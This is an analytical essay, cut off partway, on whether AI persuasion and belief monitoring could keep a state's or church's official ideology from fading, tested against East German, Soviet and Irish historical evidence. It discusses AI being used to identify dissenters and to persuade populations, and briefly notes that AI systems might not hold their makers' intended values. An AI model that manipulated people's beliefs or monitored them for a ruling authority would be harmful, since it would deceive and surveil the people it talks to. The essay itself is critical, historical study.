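# AI persuasion and propaganda as a means of keeping an official ideology from fading

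## The argument that AI could stop an official ideology from fading

An official ideology is the doctrine that a state, party or church uses to justify its authority and expects people to accept. Many institutions have kept teaching such a doctrine long after their own members stopped believing it, and some then lost their power or members. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI could end this pattern. An authority could use it to talk to each person individually, watch for doubts and control what people read, and so perhaps keep people believing for as long as it liked.

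East Germany (the GDR) is a well-documented case of a doctrine that lost its believers. Young people's identification with socialism reached its last high point in 1975, when, according to Michael Hofmann's *Was bleibt den in der DDR Aufgewachsenen?* ("What remains for those who grew up in the GDR?"), 56 per cent of young workers thought that socialism would prevail throughout the world. Another 35 per cent agreed with reservations, and 9 per cent doubted it. The next generation joined the same organisations with less conviction. In 1988 about 80 per cent of people aged 14 to 25 belonged to the Free German Youth, the party's youth league, but hardly anyone wanted to serve as one of its secretaries. The share of Leipzig school pupils who thought West Germans felt at ease in their own state rose from 38 per cent in 1978 to 67 per cent in 1988. On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall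 opened, the head of the youth league, Eberhard Aurich, gave the party's ruling Politburo a paper on the mood of the young, *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR*.

The state had worked hard to prevent this. The German Propaganda Archive's *Youth Worldview Action* (1980), a partial translation of an East German handbook for youth leaders, shows how personal the work was supposed to be. Propagandists were to learn each young person's job or studies, interests and family situation, and to seek out private conversations instead of waiting for the next meeting. The Leipzig research institute behind the book also sent the country's leaders confidential reports, which the archive describes as much less optimistic. One obvious problem with the method was that it took so much labour. A functionary could perhaps know a few dozen people this way, and had to be convincing to each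 of them.

A language model removes that limit. It is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. Its developers then train it further, using examples and ratings of its answers, until it can follow instructions and hold a conversation. Millions of copies can run at once, and each can use whatever records it has about the person it is talking to.

### Belief, policy and regimes

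Ideological commitment is sincere acceptance of the official ideology, strong enough to guide what a person does even when that requires some sacrifice. A youth-league member who attended the marches may or may not have had it. Outward compliance is saying and doing what the doctrine requires, whether or not one believes it, and the 80 per cent membership figure can show only this. Ideological drift is a gradual shift in people's beliefs away from the official ideology over years or generations. The two Leipzig surveys give some evidence of it, because pupils from two different cohorts answered the same question.

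Legitimacy is the belief among an institution's subjects or members that it has the right to rule or teach. It often goes with commitment but can rest on other things. Hofmann describes an older East German generation that came to terms with the system largely because their own lives had improved under it. People like that may accept a government's right to rule while caring little for its philosophy, and they may stop accepting it when their lives stop improving.

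Drift can lead to a change of policy or the fall of a regime, but it is distinct from both. Policy can change while belief grows stronger, as in East Germany, where the leadership liberalised somewhat in the early 1970s. Hofmann counts this among the reasons why identification with socialism rose to its peak in 1975. A regime can also fall for reasons other than lost belief, as Nazi Germany did when foreign armies defeated it, or survive for decades after its population has quietly stopped believing. An authority that halted drift altogether would therefore remove one danger to itself, but it would still face the risks of military defeat and bankruptcy.

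### Six premises

The claim that AI could keep an official ideology from fading indefinitely comes apart into six premises.

1. Loss of commitment has been a real cause of institutional change.
2. An authority could learn who is losing belief.
3. AI could change individual beliefs or hold them in place.
4. The authority could keep the effect up for whole lifetimes and pass it on to new generations.
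5. It could shut out rival information, or outweigh it, without provoking serious resistance.
6. Those who run the system would keep the doctrine themselves.

Hofmann's account of East Germany supports a modest reading of premise 1. He argues that the young people who left in 1989 did so because it was common sense to them that life was better elsewhere, not because they could no longer bear the repression. Socialist ideals hardly held them back. On this account, belief had restrained people from acting on an economic motive to leave, until it faded. That is a causal role, but a different one from sustaining the whole system. It also leaves open whether even much stronger belief would have restrained people who could see West German living standards.

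Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes strong versions of premises 2 and 3 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so. He also expects that much more powerful versions of today's models, present in people's daily lives for months or years, could persuade many and possibly most people to adopt any desired ideology.

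The evidence he gives for the second claim is thin. He points to "AI psychosis", the delusions that some heavy users of chatbots have developed, and to people's attachments to AI companions. Both suggest that a model can get a strong hold on some users, but they don't show that anyone can choose what those users end up believing. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, likewise argues that instilling a specific belief seems much harder than inducing the sort of delusion that brain damage produces. It suggests that beliefs about whom to trust may be an exception, because they may be close to those natural delusions and so easier to manipulate. Cults might be an example.

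That loophole matters for premise 4 because a persuader who has won someone's trust need not convince them permanently in one go. The essay argues that it is enough for the person to treat the AI as a better source of advice than others and return to it before the effect wears off. Persuasion today is limited by the amount of personal time one human can give another. If AI lifts that limit, ideologies could keep their adherents more reliably and pass to children with less distortion. Parents would then have a further reason to let their children see only approved material, since a rival's AI might otherwise persuade them first. In the extreme case, the result is isolated ideological camps or stable authoritarianism.

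The essay gives only a 15 per cent probability that "highly competent" AI persuasion becomes feasible at least a year before AI can do long-range strategic planning. Persuasion meets this standard if a person who is warned that the AI may lie and fake its evidence, and who talks to it anyway, has an even chance of ending up trusting it above other sources for at least the next few days. The essay gives 30 per cent each for a less persuasive AI companion or assistant. It calls these "very made-up numbers", and they are of little use as forecasts now because they date from a time when GPT-3 was a current model. Its reasons for doubt are less dated. Humans evolved among others who were trying to manipulate them, so easy tricks should be scarce. Also, only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, despite the efforts of campaigns and media.

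Premise 5 depends on who else has the same tools. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an experimental study, suggests that such AI could consolidate influence among actors who are already powerful and give leverage to whoever builds and controls the best systems. It also raises the possibility that, if the AI became cheap and widely available, it could instead help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. An authority that relies on premise 5 has to prevent this second outcome within its own territory. Amodei thinks such an authority often could, because he expects defences against AI propaganda to work only for people with comparably powerful AI, which the subjects of an autocracy would not have.

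Premise 6 could fail because leaders die, officials grow cynical, and AI systems may not hold the values their makers intended. If a successor adopts a new doctrine, the persuasion system will spread it as efficiently as it spread the old one. This premise is easy to forget because people usually picture propaganda as rulers who believe persuading subjects who waver.

### What "indefinitely" asks for

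For a doctrine to last indefinitely, all six premises have to keep holding. That includes premise 1, although it looks like a claim about the past. If commitment stopped mattering to an institution's survival, preserving commitment would no longer protect the institution. The other five premises describe conditions that somebody has to maintain every year.

The arrangement is likely to last for centuries only if its yearly risk of failure is very low. Let *p* be the chance that it fails beyond repair in any one year. If *p* stays constant and the years are independent, the chance that the arrangement is still working after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the arrangement has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and the odds drop below even in the 69th year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is roughly 1 in 23,000. To raise that chance to about 37 per cent, the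 authority would have to cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent.

That 1 per cent is the risk for the whole arrangement. If each of the six premises had its own 1 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of the others, the chance of all six lasting the century would be about 1 in 400. Real failures would probably overlap, as when an economic crisis discredits the doctrine, leaves no money for censorship and splits the leadership in the same year. Overlap improves the authority's odds somewhat, because the same number of failures would be concentrated in fewer years.

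The assumption that *p* is constant is the easiest to challenge. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a government secure for ten years could use them to make itself secure for the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose the risk of failure is 10 per cent in the first decade, 5 per cent over the next twenty years, 2.5 per cent over the forty after that, and so on, halving each time the period doubles. The government's chance of surviving then never falls below about 81 per cent. If every period instead carried the same 10 per cent risk, that chance would still sink towards zero, though more slowly than with a constant *p* because the periods get longer. An argument for permanence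 therefore needs a reason for the risk to keep falling, and showing that a government could be secure for the next ten years doesn't provide one.

Published estimates of the risk of perpetual totalitarianism differ widely. The economist Bryan Caplan put the risk within the next thousand years at 5 per cent. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts it much lower, arguing that most long-lasting forms would not be truly perpetual. Both estimates concern a regime's hold on power, which can last even if the people it rules believe none of its ideology.

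### Lock-in, and three routes to it

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman at Forethought, makes the fullest case that values could become permanent. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It counts a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a given time if the feature's long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability.

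Under this definition, the rulers of a locked-in society may be perfectly able to drop their doctrine, so long as they predictably won't. MacAskill regards such cases as central and prefers the definition for that reason, though he admits that it draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary long-lasting influence. The three authors have in mind values that last for at least millions of years. A church that held its members to one creed for three centuries would have achieved something remarkable, but it would fall far short of this standard.

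Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past instability is weak evidence about the future. In support, they list four reasons why governments have not lasted, though they don't claim the list is complete.

- **Foreign intervention.** The Aztec empire stood for about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state by example, as when Soviet party members saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier.
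- **Ageing and death.** Successors may think differently from the leaders they replace, and in democracies new generations of voters do the same. The size of the effect is in doubt: an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.
- **New technology and new forms of social organisation.** Agriculture favoured hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
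- **Internal rebellion.** Either the army or some other essential group turns on the government or stands aside, or the rebels are strong enough to win even though the government's supporters stay loyal.

Popular loss of belief has no entry of its own in the list, but it appears within other entries, in the disillusioned party members and the new generations of voters. Persuading the public also plays almost no part in the remedies. A world government would have no foreign rivals, AI systems need not age, and a power that is already dominant could absorb new inventions. If machines loyal to the institution did the work of soldiers and officials, no essential supporters would remain to defect. The three authors think that control over the spread of ideas would be "much less necessary" in such a society than in human dictatorships, since the rest of the population could not threaten the institution.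 They allow two partial exceptions, because some ideas might unsettle the AI systems themselves and some technologies might be too dangerous to let spread.

*AGI and Lock-in* does not argue that indoctrination could be permanent, so citing it for that claim is a mistake. There are three separate routes to a lasting doctrine, and they depend on different premises.

Persuading existing people is the route that needs all six, because nobody designed their minds, they have other sources of experience, and they die and are replaced by new people.

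A regime that designed new beings to agree with its ideology would avoid much of that labour. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that with advanced enough technology, parents could choose the preferences of biological children too. A dictatorship would not need to watch such a population, because its subjects would sincerely endorse the regime. Whether premises 3 and 4 hold would then depend on engineering.

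If a regime replaces its human supporters with machines, its survival no longer depends much on what the population believes. Amodei writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often refuse to be as inhumane as the orders require. Without those people, premise 1 loses most of its force, and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 6, now applied to machines.

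The third route, an administration without people, suits a state better than a church. A state can survive on obedience, so its rulers might be satisfied once nobody could disobey, but a church with automated clergy and no congregation has lost its purpose. Persuasion is also further along, because conversational AI is already in wide use, while populations of designed minds and administrations without people are not.

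### How experiments measure persuasion

Evidence on premise 3 comes mostly from randomised experiments, which assign people by chance either to receive a message or to join a comparison group that gets a different message or none. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, in opinions and everything else, so a later difference greater than chance alone would produce is caused by the message. Comparing people who use a persuasive source with people who don't would be misleading without random assignment, because the users may have already agreed with the source. To test whether AI persuades better than a human expert, researchers randomly assign people to talk with one or the other.

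The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between those who received the message and the comparison group. Researchers often state it in percentage points. If 40 per cent of the comparison group support a policy and 45 per cent of those who received the message do, the effect is 5 percentage points. It can also be described as a 12.5 per cent increase, which sounds larger. Where people mark their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is usually given in points on that scale. An average effect of 5 points may mean that everyone shifted a little, or that one person in ten shifted by 50 points and the rest not at all. This distinction matters greatly to a ruler worried about a small group of committed dissidents, because the average does not show whether their opinions changed.

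Results from studies that use different scales can be compared in standard deviations, which measure how widely opinions spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points on the 0-to-100 scale, a shift of 5 points equals 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the exact middle of the comparison group to ahead of about 58 per cent of it, a change most people would not notice in a neighbour.

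These numbers measure what people tell researchers. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that the beliefs people profess can differ from those that guide their actions, and that data on lasting changes in behaviour are harder to collect. The follow-ups are also short compared with the lifetimes that premise 4 is about. To measure retention, the share of an effect that is still measurable after a given interval, researchers have to find the same people again. Follow-ups of persuasion by conversational AI had been done at one and two months before *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which followed its participants for longer.

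## How states and churches lost their believers

Official ideologies have usually faded over decades, but experiments on persuasion follow people for only weeks or months. The evidence for premise 1, that loss of commitment has changed institutions, therefore comes from censuses, archives and repeated surveys. The premise is almost true by definition for churches, which can't do without believers. It is harder to establish for states, because they can survive on obedience, so evidence that people stopped believing doesn't by itself show that their disbelief damaged the state.

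People can lose commitment to a doctrine because its predictions fail, because they see that others live better without it, or because a scandal discredits those who teach it. Commitment can also fade while everyone keeps performing the rituals. And it can fall without anyone changing their mind, when committed people die and less committed ones replace them. A better persuader would help much more against some of these causes than against others.

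### The Soviet campaign for atheism

The Soviet Communist Party tried for about seventy years to rid its population of religion. *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (Froese, 2004) describes the Party's replacement, "scientific atheism", as a kind of state church, with a moral code, a purpose for human life, ceremonies and missionaries. Schools taught it daily and sometimes told pupils to convert a relative as homework. The state killed or imprisoned many clergy and closed their churches. The number of Russian Orthodox churches fell from 54,000 in 1914 to 39,000 in 1928 and 4,200 in 1941. For a time the state also replaced the seven-day week with five working days and a day off, so that most Sundays fell on working days.

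The League of Militant Atheists led the Soviet campaign against religion before the Second World War. By its own count, it grew from 87,000 members in 1926 to 5.67 million in 1932. Froese doubts the later figure, since the Communist Party had only about 1.8 million members that year and a society for militant atheists is unlikely to have been three times as popular. About half of the League's members lived in Moscow and Leningrad. To reach everyone else, it adopted a plan for a million local cells, 600,000 of them in the countryside, and aimed to make Soviet society wholly secular by 1937.

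The League had taught that religion was a symptom of injustice and would wither under socialism. This prediction was unusually easy to test, and the League's president, Emelian Yaroslavsky, tested it by getting a question on religion into the 1937 census. Just over 56 per cent of the population said they were believers. Officials broke off the analysis, and no later Soviet census asked the question. The League still did not doubt its theory. It now called religion a cause of society's remaining problems and blamed believers for the survival of belief. Yaroslavsky concluded that "several hundred reactionary zealots of religion" had to die. A failed prediction can therefore leave a doctrine's guardians as committed as before. Ordinary citizens had little chance to draw their own conclusions, because the state never published the figures.

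Froese blames the campaign's failure on the doctrine and the people who preached it. Scientific atheism treated religion as if it were a set of mistaken claims about the visible world. Campaigners used posters to tell peasants to choose between the cross and the tractor, but the peasants fixed crosses to their tractors and priests held thanksgiving services when the machines arrived. Scientists examined holy water under a microscope and found nothing special, which proved little to people who had never expected holiness to be visible. The lecturers often knew little about religion or science, and audiences embarrassed them with questions such as why a socialist country had so many neglected children. Able scholars avoided the subject, and the party forbade open discussion of the doctrine's weaknesses, even to improve it.

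Froese attributes all this to a common problem with monopolies. When the state guarantees a creed, its officials don't have to win anyone over, so they stop trying. Small Protestant groups had already learned to recruit under tsarist repression, and they continued to do so. They turned birthday parties into Sunday schools and had their best preachers speak at funerals, where unbelieving relatives would hear them. According to the estimates Froese uses, Christians outside the Orthodox and Roman Catholic churches rose from 11 to 31 per cent of the Russian population between 1900 and 1970.

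A language model would fix part of this problem, since it could answer questions about scripture and physics better than the lecturers did, and without getting flustered. It could do less about a doctrine with poor answers to the questions people care about, and a state or church without competitors would still have little reason to notice that those answers were poor.

The size and speed of the decline are a serious objection to calling the campaign a failure. Nearly 100 per cent of people in the territories that became the Soviet Union were religious in 1900, so 56 per cent in 1937 looks like an enormous success, and Froese himself calls the drop dramatic. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025), in *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, estimate that a country's full religious decline ordinarily takes close to 250 years, whereas the Soviet state got almost half the population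 to disown religion in twenty.

Part of that drop is probably an illusion. The figure for 1900 is an estimate that counts almost everyone as a believer, while the census asked people to declare their beliefs during a year of mass arrests, so some believers must have lied. The same doubt applies to a Soviet survey of 60,000 people in the Voronezh region in 1965–67, which classed only 22 per cent as religious, when independent estimates for the whole country were about half. The survey also classed 12 per cent as active atheists who tried to convert others. Froese points out that this would have meant 29 million atheist missionaries nationwide, although the official atheist organisation then had 1.8 million members.

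Religious practice did collapse, whatever people privately thought. In Estonia, church confirmations fell from 10,000 in 1957 to 488 in 1970, while a state coming-of-age festival grew from 36 participants to about 7,000 within four years. By their children's later recollections, only 4 per cent of Russian parents went to church by 1970, and half of those left the children at home. But few people became convinced atheists. By the most generous estimates, under a quarter of Russians were convinced atheists in the communist period, and about 5 per cent were soon after it. The party was much better at stopping people from practising their old faith than at instilling a new one, which an authority must be able to do if it wants to keep its own doctrine alive.

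### How many people believed in communism

Disbelief in God is only one part of communist doctrine. In the mid to late 1990s the political scientists William Miller, Stephen White and Paul Heywood asked people in five countries whether they had ever believed in communist ideals and whether they still did. *Belief in Communism*, a blog post first published on Econlib, reproduces the answers.

| Country | Ever believed (%) | Believe now (%) |
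|---|---|---|
| Russia | 60 | 19 |
| Ukraine | 52 | 17 |
| Slovakia | 36 | 23 |
| Czech Republic | 29 | 15 |
| Hungary | 29 | 21 |

Most people in Russia and Ukraine seem to have believed the doctrine and then stopped. Hungary and the Czech lands are harder to reconcile with premise 1. Fewer than a third of people there remembered ever believing, yet communist parties governed both for about four decades. Soviet troops intervened to preserve communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. With that backing, a government could apparently stay in power with only a minority of believers.

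All these figures depend on memory. People tend to recall their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, and by the 1990s many had reason to be embarrassed about having believed. Both would make the figures too low. Nostalgia during the hard years after the collapse could have made them too high. "Communist ideals" is also vague, since a person could take it to mean equality and free health care while thinking the party had no right to rule. And nobody asked when people had stopped believing. If most Russians lost their faith only in 1991, while the state was already dissolving, their loss of faith can't have caused the collapse.

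Even among former Communist Party activists, only 26 per cent felt positively about Marxism-Leninism in early 1992, according to a survey of 2,106 urban Russians used in McAllister and White's *Communists, Democracy, and Reform in Post-Communist Russia*. The figure was 14 per cent among people who had never joined the party and 64 per cent among the 47 respondents who still counted themselves members. Of the 248 respondents who were or had been members, about half recalled spending at least a few hours a week on party work. The true figure was probably higher, because such work was illegal at the time of the survey. Many had joined to advance their careers. McAllister and White quote a comparison between late party membership and an Englishman's membership of the Anglican church, which also revealed little about his beliefs. *The CPSU and Its Members* (1996) cites another 1992 survey in which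 a third of former members said they believed in God.

Some of those activists may have been sincere in 1980 and disillusioned by 1992, so the survey doesn't prove they had been pretending. It does show that people who had devoted several hours a week to the doctrine could end up believing little of it.

In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, argues that after Stalin's death nobody had the authority to settle what ideological language should mean. Officials played safe by copying phrases from earlier texts, and speeches and resolutions grew steadily more alike. At youth-league meetings, people voted for resolutions without paying much attention to them. Voting in favour confirmed that they were normal members in good standing and got the meeting over with, so they could turn to things that interested them.

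Yurchak argues that many of these people took equality or mutual help seriously as socialist values but treated the official wording as a formality. He does not think they were secret anti-communists. They assumed the system would last for ever, yet adjusted quite easily when it began to collapse. His evidence comes largely from interviews, letters and diaries of educated city-dwellers, so it may fit factory workers and villagers less well. If he is right about even this group, people can lose their commitment while still attending every meeting, without anyone having to lie. More official text would not have helped, however well a machine wrote it, because people had learned not to read such text for its meaning. It would be harder to ignore the meaning of a private conversation with a machine, at least until people worked out which replies were expected.

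### Losing believers without changing anyone's mind

The share of people who believe a doctrine can shrink even if every believer keeps the faith until death. Suppose a country's adults fall into six equal ten-year age groups, and 90 per cent of each group believe. Nobody changes their mind, but from now on only 60 per cent of each new group that reaches adulthood believe. After ten years the oldest group has died and a new one has joined, so the share of believers among all adults has fallen from 90 to 85 per cent. It falls another 5 points each decade until it settles at 60 per cent after sixty years.

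Demographers call this cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in a given period. In the example, the share of believers falls by half a percentage point a year, too little for most yearly surveys to detect. Persuading adults to stay loyal would not stop the decline, because they already do. To hold the total at 90 per cent by persuading only the newcomers, the authority would have to win over three out of every four unbelievers in each new group.

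Stolz and colleagues think that most religious decline happens this way. They compared adults under 40 with older adults in 111 countries, using Pew Research Center surveys from 2008 to 2023, and found a regular order. In very religious countries, the young differ mainly in attending services less often. In moderately religious ones, they also find religion less important and are less likely to claim one. In the least religious countries, hardly anyone of any age attends, and the remaining difference is in whether people say they belong to a religion. *How religion declines around the world* (Hackett 2025), a summary by one of the study's authors, gives Senegal and Denmark as examples. In Senegal, 78 per cent of older adults attend weekly and younger adults are 14 points less likely to, yet almost everybody in both groups is Muslim and considers religion very important. In Denmark, 79 per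 cent of older adults still belong to a religion, and those under 40 are 26 points less likely to.

On this account, people give up the most demanding part of a religion first and the religious label last, so an authority that counts members will notice the decline late. The study also offers an explanation for why children end up less devout than their parents. People are more inclined to believe a claim when those who make it act on it in ways that are hard to fake. Parents who send a child to religious instruction but skip church themselves teach the doctrine without acting on it, and the child notices. An AI teacher would have a similar problem because it could explain the doctrine as often as needed but couldn't make personal sacrifices for it.

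A comparison of young and old in one survey can't prove any of this, because the young may grow more devout with age. Repeated surveys don't fully solve the problem. A person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so no statistical method can fully separate the effects of growing older from those of living through certain events or belonging to a certain generation. Stolz and colleagues checked 17 countries with at least five surveys each. Most followed the expected course, but South Africa grew more religious. The data cover forty years of a process that supposedly takes 250, and the calculation assumes that the process runs at the same speed everywhere.

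The sequence also fails in post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, such as Russia and Georgia, where the young are about as religious as the old and sometimes more so. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to communist repression followed by a nationalist religious revival. Formerly communist countries with a Catholic or Protestant tradition, such as the Czech Republic, had no revival of that size and fit the usual pattern fairly well. State pressure could apparently do lasting damage to religion in some places but produce a rebound in others. Stolz and colleagues suggest that state policy often has limited influence in the long run. For example, South Korean regulation in the late 1960s and 1970s set off a revival of Protestantism and Buddhism that did not last.

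By 2024, half of South Korean adults had left their childhood religion, the highest share mentioned in *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (Lesage, Starr and Miner, 2025), a Pew study of 36 countries. The figure was 36 per cent in the Netherlands, 28 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent in Brazil, and most of those who left joined no other religion. In Germany, nearly 20 people had left Christianity for each one who had joined it. These people changed at least what they call themselves, so the simple model in which everyone keeps a fixed belief for life is incomplete. In most of the countries, older adults were about as likely as younger ones to have switched. But the survey doesn't show at what age they switched, and someone who dropped a nominal faith at 18 fits the generational account quite well.

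In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, at least 95 per cent of adults still belong to the religion they grew up in. In Israel, generational replacement even favours religion, because very observant Jews have more children than secular ones. Birth rates also help explain why religion has barely declined worldwide. Pew Research Center (2025) estimates that about 76 per cent of people were religious in 2020, only one percentage point fewer than in 2010. A religion can therefore keep nearly all its members over a lifetime without AI, although nobody knows whether these four countries have escaped the decline or not yet begun it.

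### The Catholic Church in Ireland

Few churches in a democracy have had as much influence over their members' upbringing as the Catholic Church in Ireland. In 1965 members of religious orders made up 60 per cent of secondary-school teachers, according to McAndrew's *Gradualist change or sudden collapse?* (2023), and former pupils remember the stress of having their morals watched. Even now, 88.3 per cent of primary schools have a Catholic ethos, according to gov.ie's *Patronage/Ethos*.

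The schools did not keep their pupils going to Mass. Weekly attendance fell from 91 per cent in 1975 to 27 per cent in 2020, according to figures in America (2024), a Jesuit magazine. The Catholic share of the population held up for longer, slipping from 94.9 per cent in 1961 to 91 per cent in 1991, before dropping to 79 per cent in 2016 and 69 per cent in 2022, according to the Irish Examiner's *Census*. The last drop looks steeper than it should because the 2022 form added "if any" to the question about religion and moved "No religion" to the top of the list. Only 53 per cent of people aged 25 to 29 called themselves Catholic in that census, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Religion*. Immigrants also lower these figures, since 77 per cent of Irish citizens of all ages were Catholic, compared with 69 per cent of the whole population.

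Many people date the Catholic Church's fall in Ireland to May 1992, when the press revealed that Bishop Eamonn Casey had used church funds to support his teenage child. A woman in a long-running study in Cork said that the Casey affair had damaged her whole life, because she lost her daughter's trust over it. Much worse revelations followed, including a government commission's 2009 report on the sexual abuse of children by priests in the Dublin archdiocese. Turpin, in *Unholy Catholic Ireland*, quotes the commission's finding that until the mid-1990s the archdiocese had cared above all about secrecy and avoiding scandal.

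McAndrew thinks the scandals hit a church that was already losing people. She used surveys from 1981, 1990, 1999 and 2008 to follow the same cohorts. Each cohort's belief in things like God, heaven and sin stayed roughly level, but every cohort born after the 1930s believed less than those born before it, which is the pattern expected when less religious generations replace more religious ones. Weekly attendance, however, had collapsed by 1999 among people born in the 1970s, and it also looked weaker than in 1990 among those born in the 1950s and 1960s. A shock in the 1990s would explain this better than replacement would, but there are too few surveys to be sure.

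Earlier disclosures of abuse in church-run institutions had caused much less outcry. They had appeared in official and press reports from the 1930s, a play from the 1960s and survivors' memoirs from the 1980s. McAndrew argues that by 1992 a growing number of doubters had made the public readier to listen. Much of their doubt came from comparing Ireland with other countries. Emigrants brought back news of other ways to live, and Irish nurses worked in Britain's public health service, a model that Irish defenders of religious values saw as a threat. By the late 1950s much of Ireland could receive the BBC. Secondary education became free in 1967, and incomes caught up with those of leading economies by about 2001, so families had less need of the Church's schools and charity.

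Better arguments for Catholic teaching would have done little to counter the scandals, which were about what bishops did. Secrecy protected the Church for decades, but when it failed, the secrecy became one of the main accusations against the Church.

Affection for Catholic ritual has outlasted much of the belief. More than 85 per cent of every cohort McAndrew examined thought it important to mark a birth with a religious ceremony, and that share hardly declined over the years. The Irish Examiner's *Primary schools to find out next week if parents want to drop religious ethos* describes a survey of 200,000 households in which only 40 per cent of parents with children at religious schools wanted to drop the religious ethos. The majority are evidently content with the Church, though most Catholics skip its services.

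The decline may have paused in Ireland. The Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference's *Turning the Tide?* (2026), which the bishops commissioned from outside researchers, reports a recovery in recent survey data. According to Zeale's *Report suggests secularization in Ireland may be slowing*, the share of adults who called themselves Catholic rose from 52 per cent in 2020–22 to 59 per cent in 2023–24, and weekly Mass attendance among young Catholics rose from 7 to 17 per cent. The earlier survey took place during the pandemic, when many people could not go to Mass. Immigration has also helped. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reports that people born abroad made up 18 per cent of Ireland's Catholics in 2023–24, up from 6 per cent two decades earlier.

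### Did lost belief bring down the Soviet Union?

The Communist Party of the Soviet Union had over 19 million members in January 1990. In August 1991, after senior party figures took part in a failed coup, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin suspended it, and hardly anyone fought to save it. The share of Russians who trusted it completely fell from 23 per cent in December 1989 to 2.3 per cent just after the coup. Loss of belief may explain why the system fell, but these figures alone don't prove it.

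In *The Disintegration of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*, Ōgushi (2005) reviews a theory close to this one. It holds that people came to find democracy and the market economy, as they saw them in the United States, more attractive than socialism, and that this loss of faith dissolved the country. If so, a technology that preserved faith would have addressed the cause directly. Ōgushi grants the theory some force but objects that it can't show how these ideas influenced Soviet citizens. The trust figures don't answer this objection, because they begin when the state was already in deep trouble. By then *glasnost*, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, had brought the party's past crimes into public discussion, and voters had defeated leading officials in the first competitive elections. Trust may have collapsed because the party was failing, and the loss of trust may then have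 hastened the end.

Economic explanations still leave some role for belief. Froese notes that until the 1970s the Soviet economy did well by its leaders' own standard of industrial and military power. When it later fell behind, it discredited a doctrine that had promised abundance and also left the state with less to offer. People who think their sacrifices serve a purpose may put up with shortages for longer, so stronger commitment could have given the state more time. But it would not have ended the shortages, and each further year of them would have given the persuaders more to explain away.

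The historian Stephen Kotkin attributes the Soviet collapse mainly to decisions by the country's leaders. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), he argues that the Soviet Union of 1985 was stagnant but stable, with little organised opposition and enormous forces at its command, and could have lasted much longer. Gorbachev sincerely believed that socialism could become humane and democratic, and his reforms took apart the party machinery that held the state together. Strengthening the public's belief in socialism would not have stopped him. Because his own belief drove the reforms, strengthening it might have made him reform faster.

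Ōgushi's own explanation, based on the party's archives, also centres on reform. Gorbachev stripped the party offices of their role in running the state, and no other centre of power took over in time. The party then failed to become one that competed for votes. Membership no longer had a purpose, so people left in great numbers and their dues stopped coming in. The party went into business to survive and scattered its property in the process. Ideological commitment could have kept members in a party that had nothing else to give them, but the crisis began when the party's role changed, while its doctrine was still officially in force.

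Ōgushi discusses an explanation by the political scientist Steven Solnick, who studied Soviet officials in the middle of the hierarchy. These officials knew more about their own affairs than their superiors did and could hide what they were doing. When Gorbachev gave them more authority, the chain of command broke. Solnick attributes this to incentives, but officials who sincerely shared the leadership's aims would have had less to hide. A ruler might therefore gain more from persuading a few hundred thousand administrators than from persuading everybody else.

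Force mattered more directly in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had kept communist governments in place against their own populations, and in 1989 Gorbachev declined to send them. Popular disbelief helped bring people out to protest, and Timur Kuran attributes the suddenness of the protests to opposition that people had kept hidden. But the Hungarian and Czech memories in the 1990s survey suggest that disbelief had been common for a long time without bringing down a government.

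These explanations are more compatible than their advocates imply. Reform and the refusal to use force can explain why the system fell when it did, and weak commitment can explain why so few of the party's 19 million members tried to save it. Premise 1 therefore holds for the Soviet Union in a limited form. Lost belief was one condition of the collapse but probably not its trigger. Stronger belief might have saved the party in August 1991, but it might also have given the coup leaders enough willing supporters to start a civil war.

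## Sincere belief, outward compliance and the monitoring of belief

Most Hungarians and Czechs did not remember ever believing in communist ideals, but for decades they went to the meetings, voted for the official candidates and put up the posters. Anyone judging by this behaviour would have thought that belief in communism was widespread.

The difference between sincere belief and outward compliance is a problem for premise 2, that an authority could learn who is losing belief. Belief monitoring means inferring what people privately believe from their speech, behaviour or records, but people produce much of that evidence knowing what the authority wants to see. How much the authority needs the information depends on whether it is kept in power by sincere belief, outward compliance, or just each person's expectation that everyone else will comply.

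### Obedience without belief

In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window, among the onions and carrots. Headquarters sent him the poster with the vegetables, and he puts it up because everyone does and because refusing could get him into trouble. He has never thought much about the unity of workers, and his customers hardly notice the slogan.

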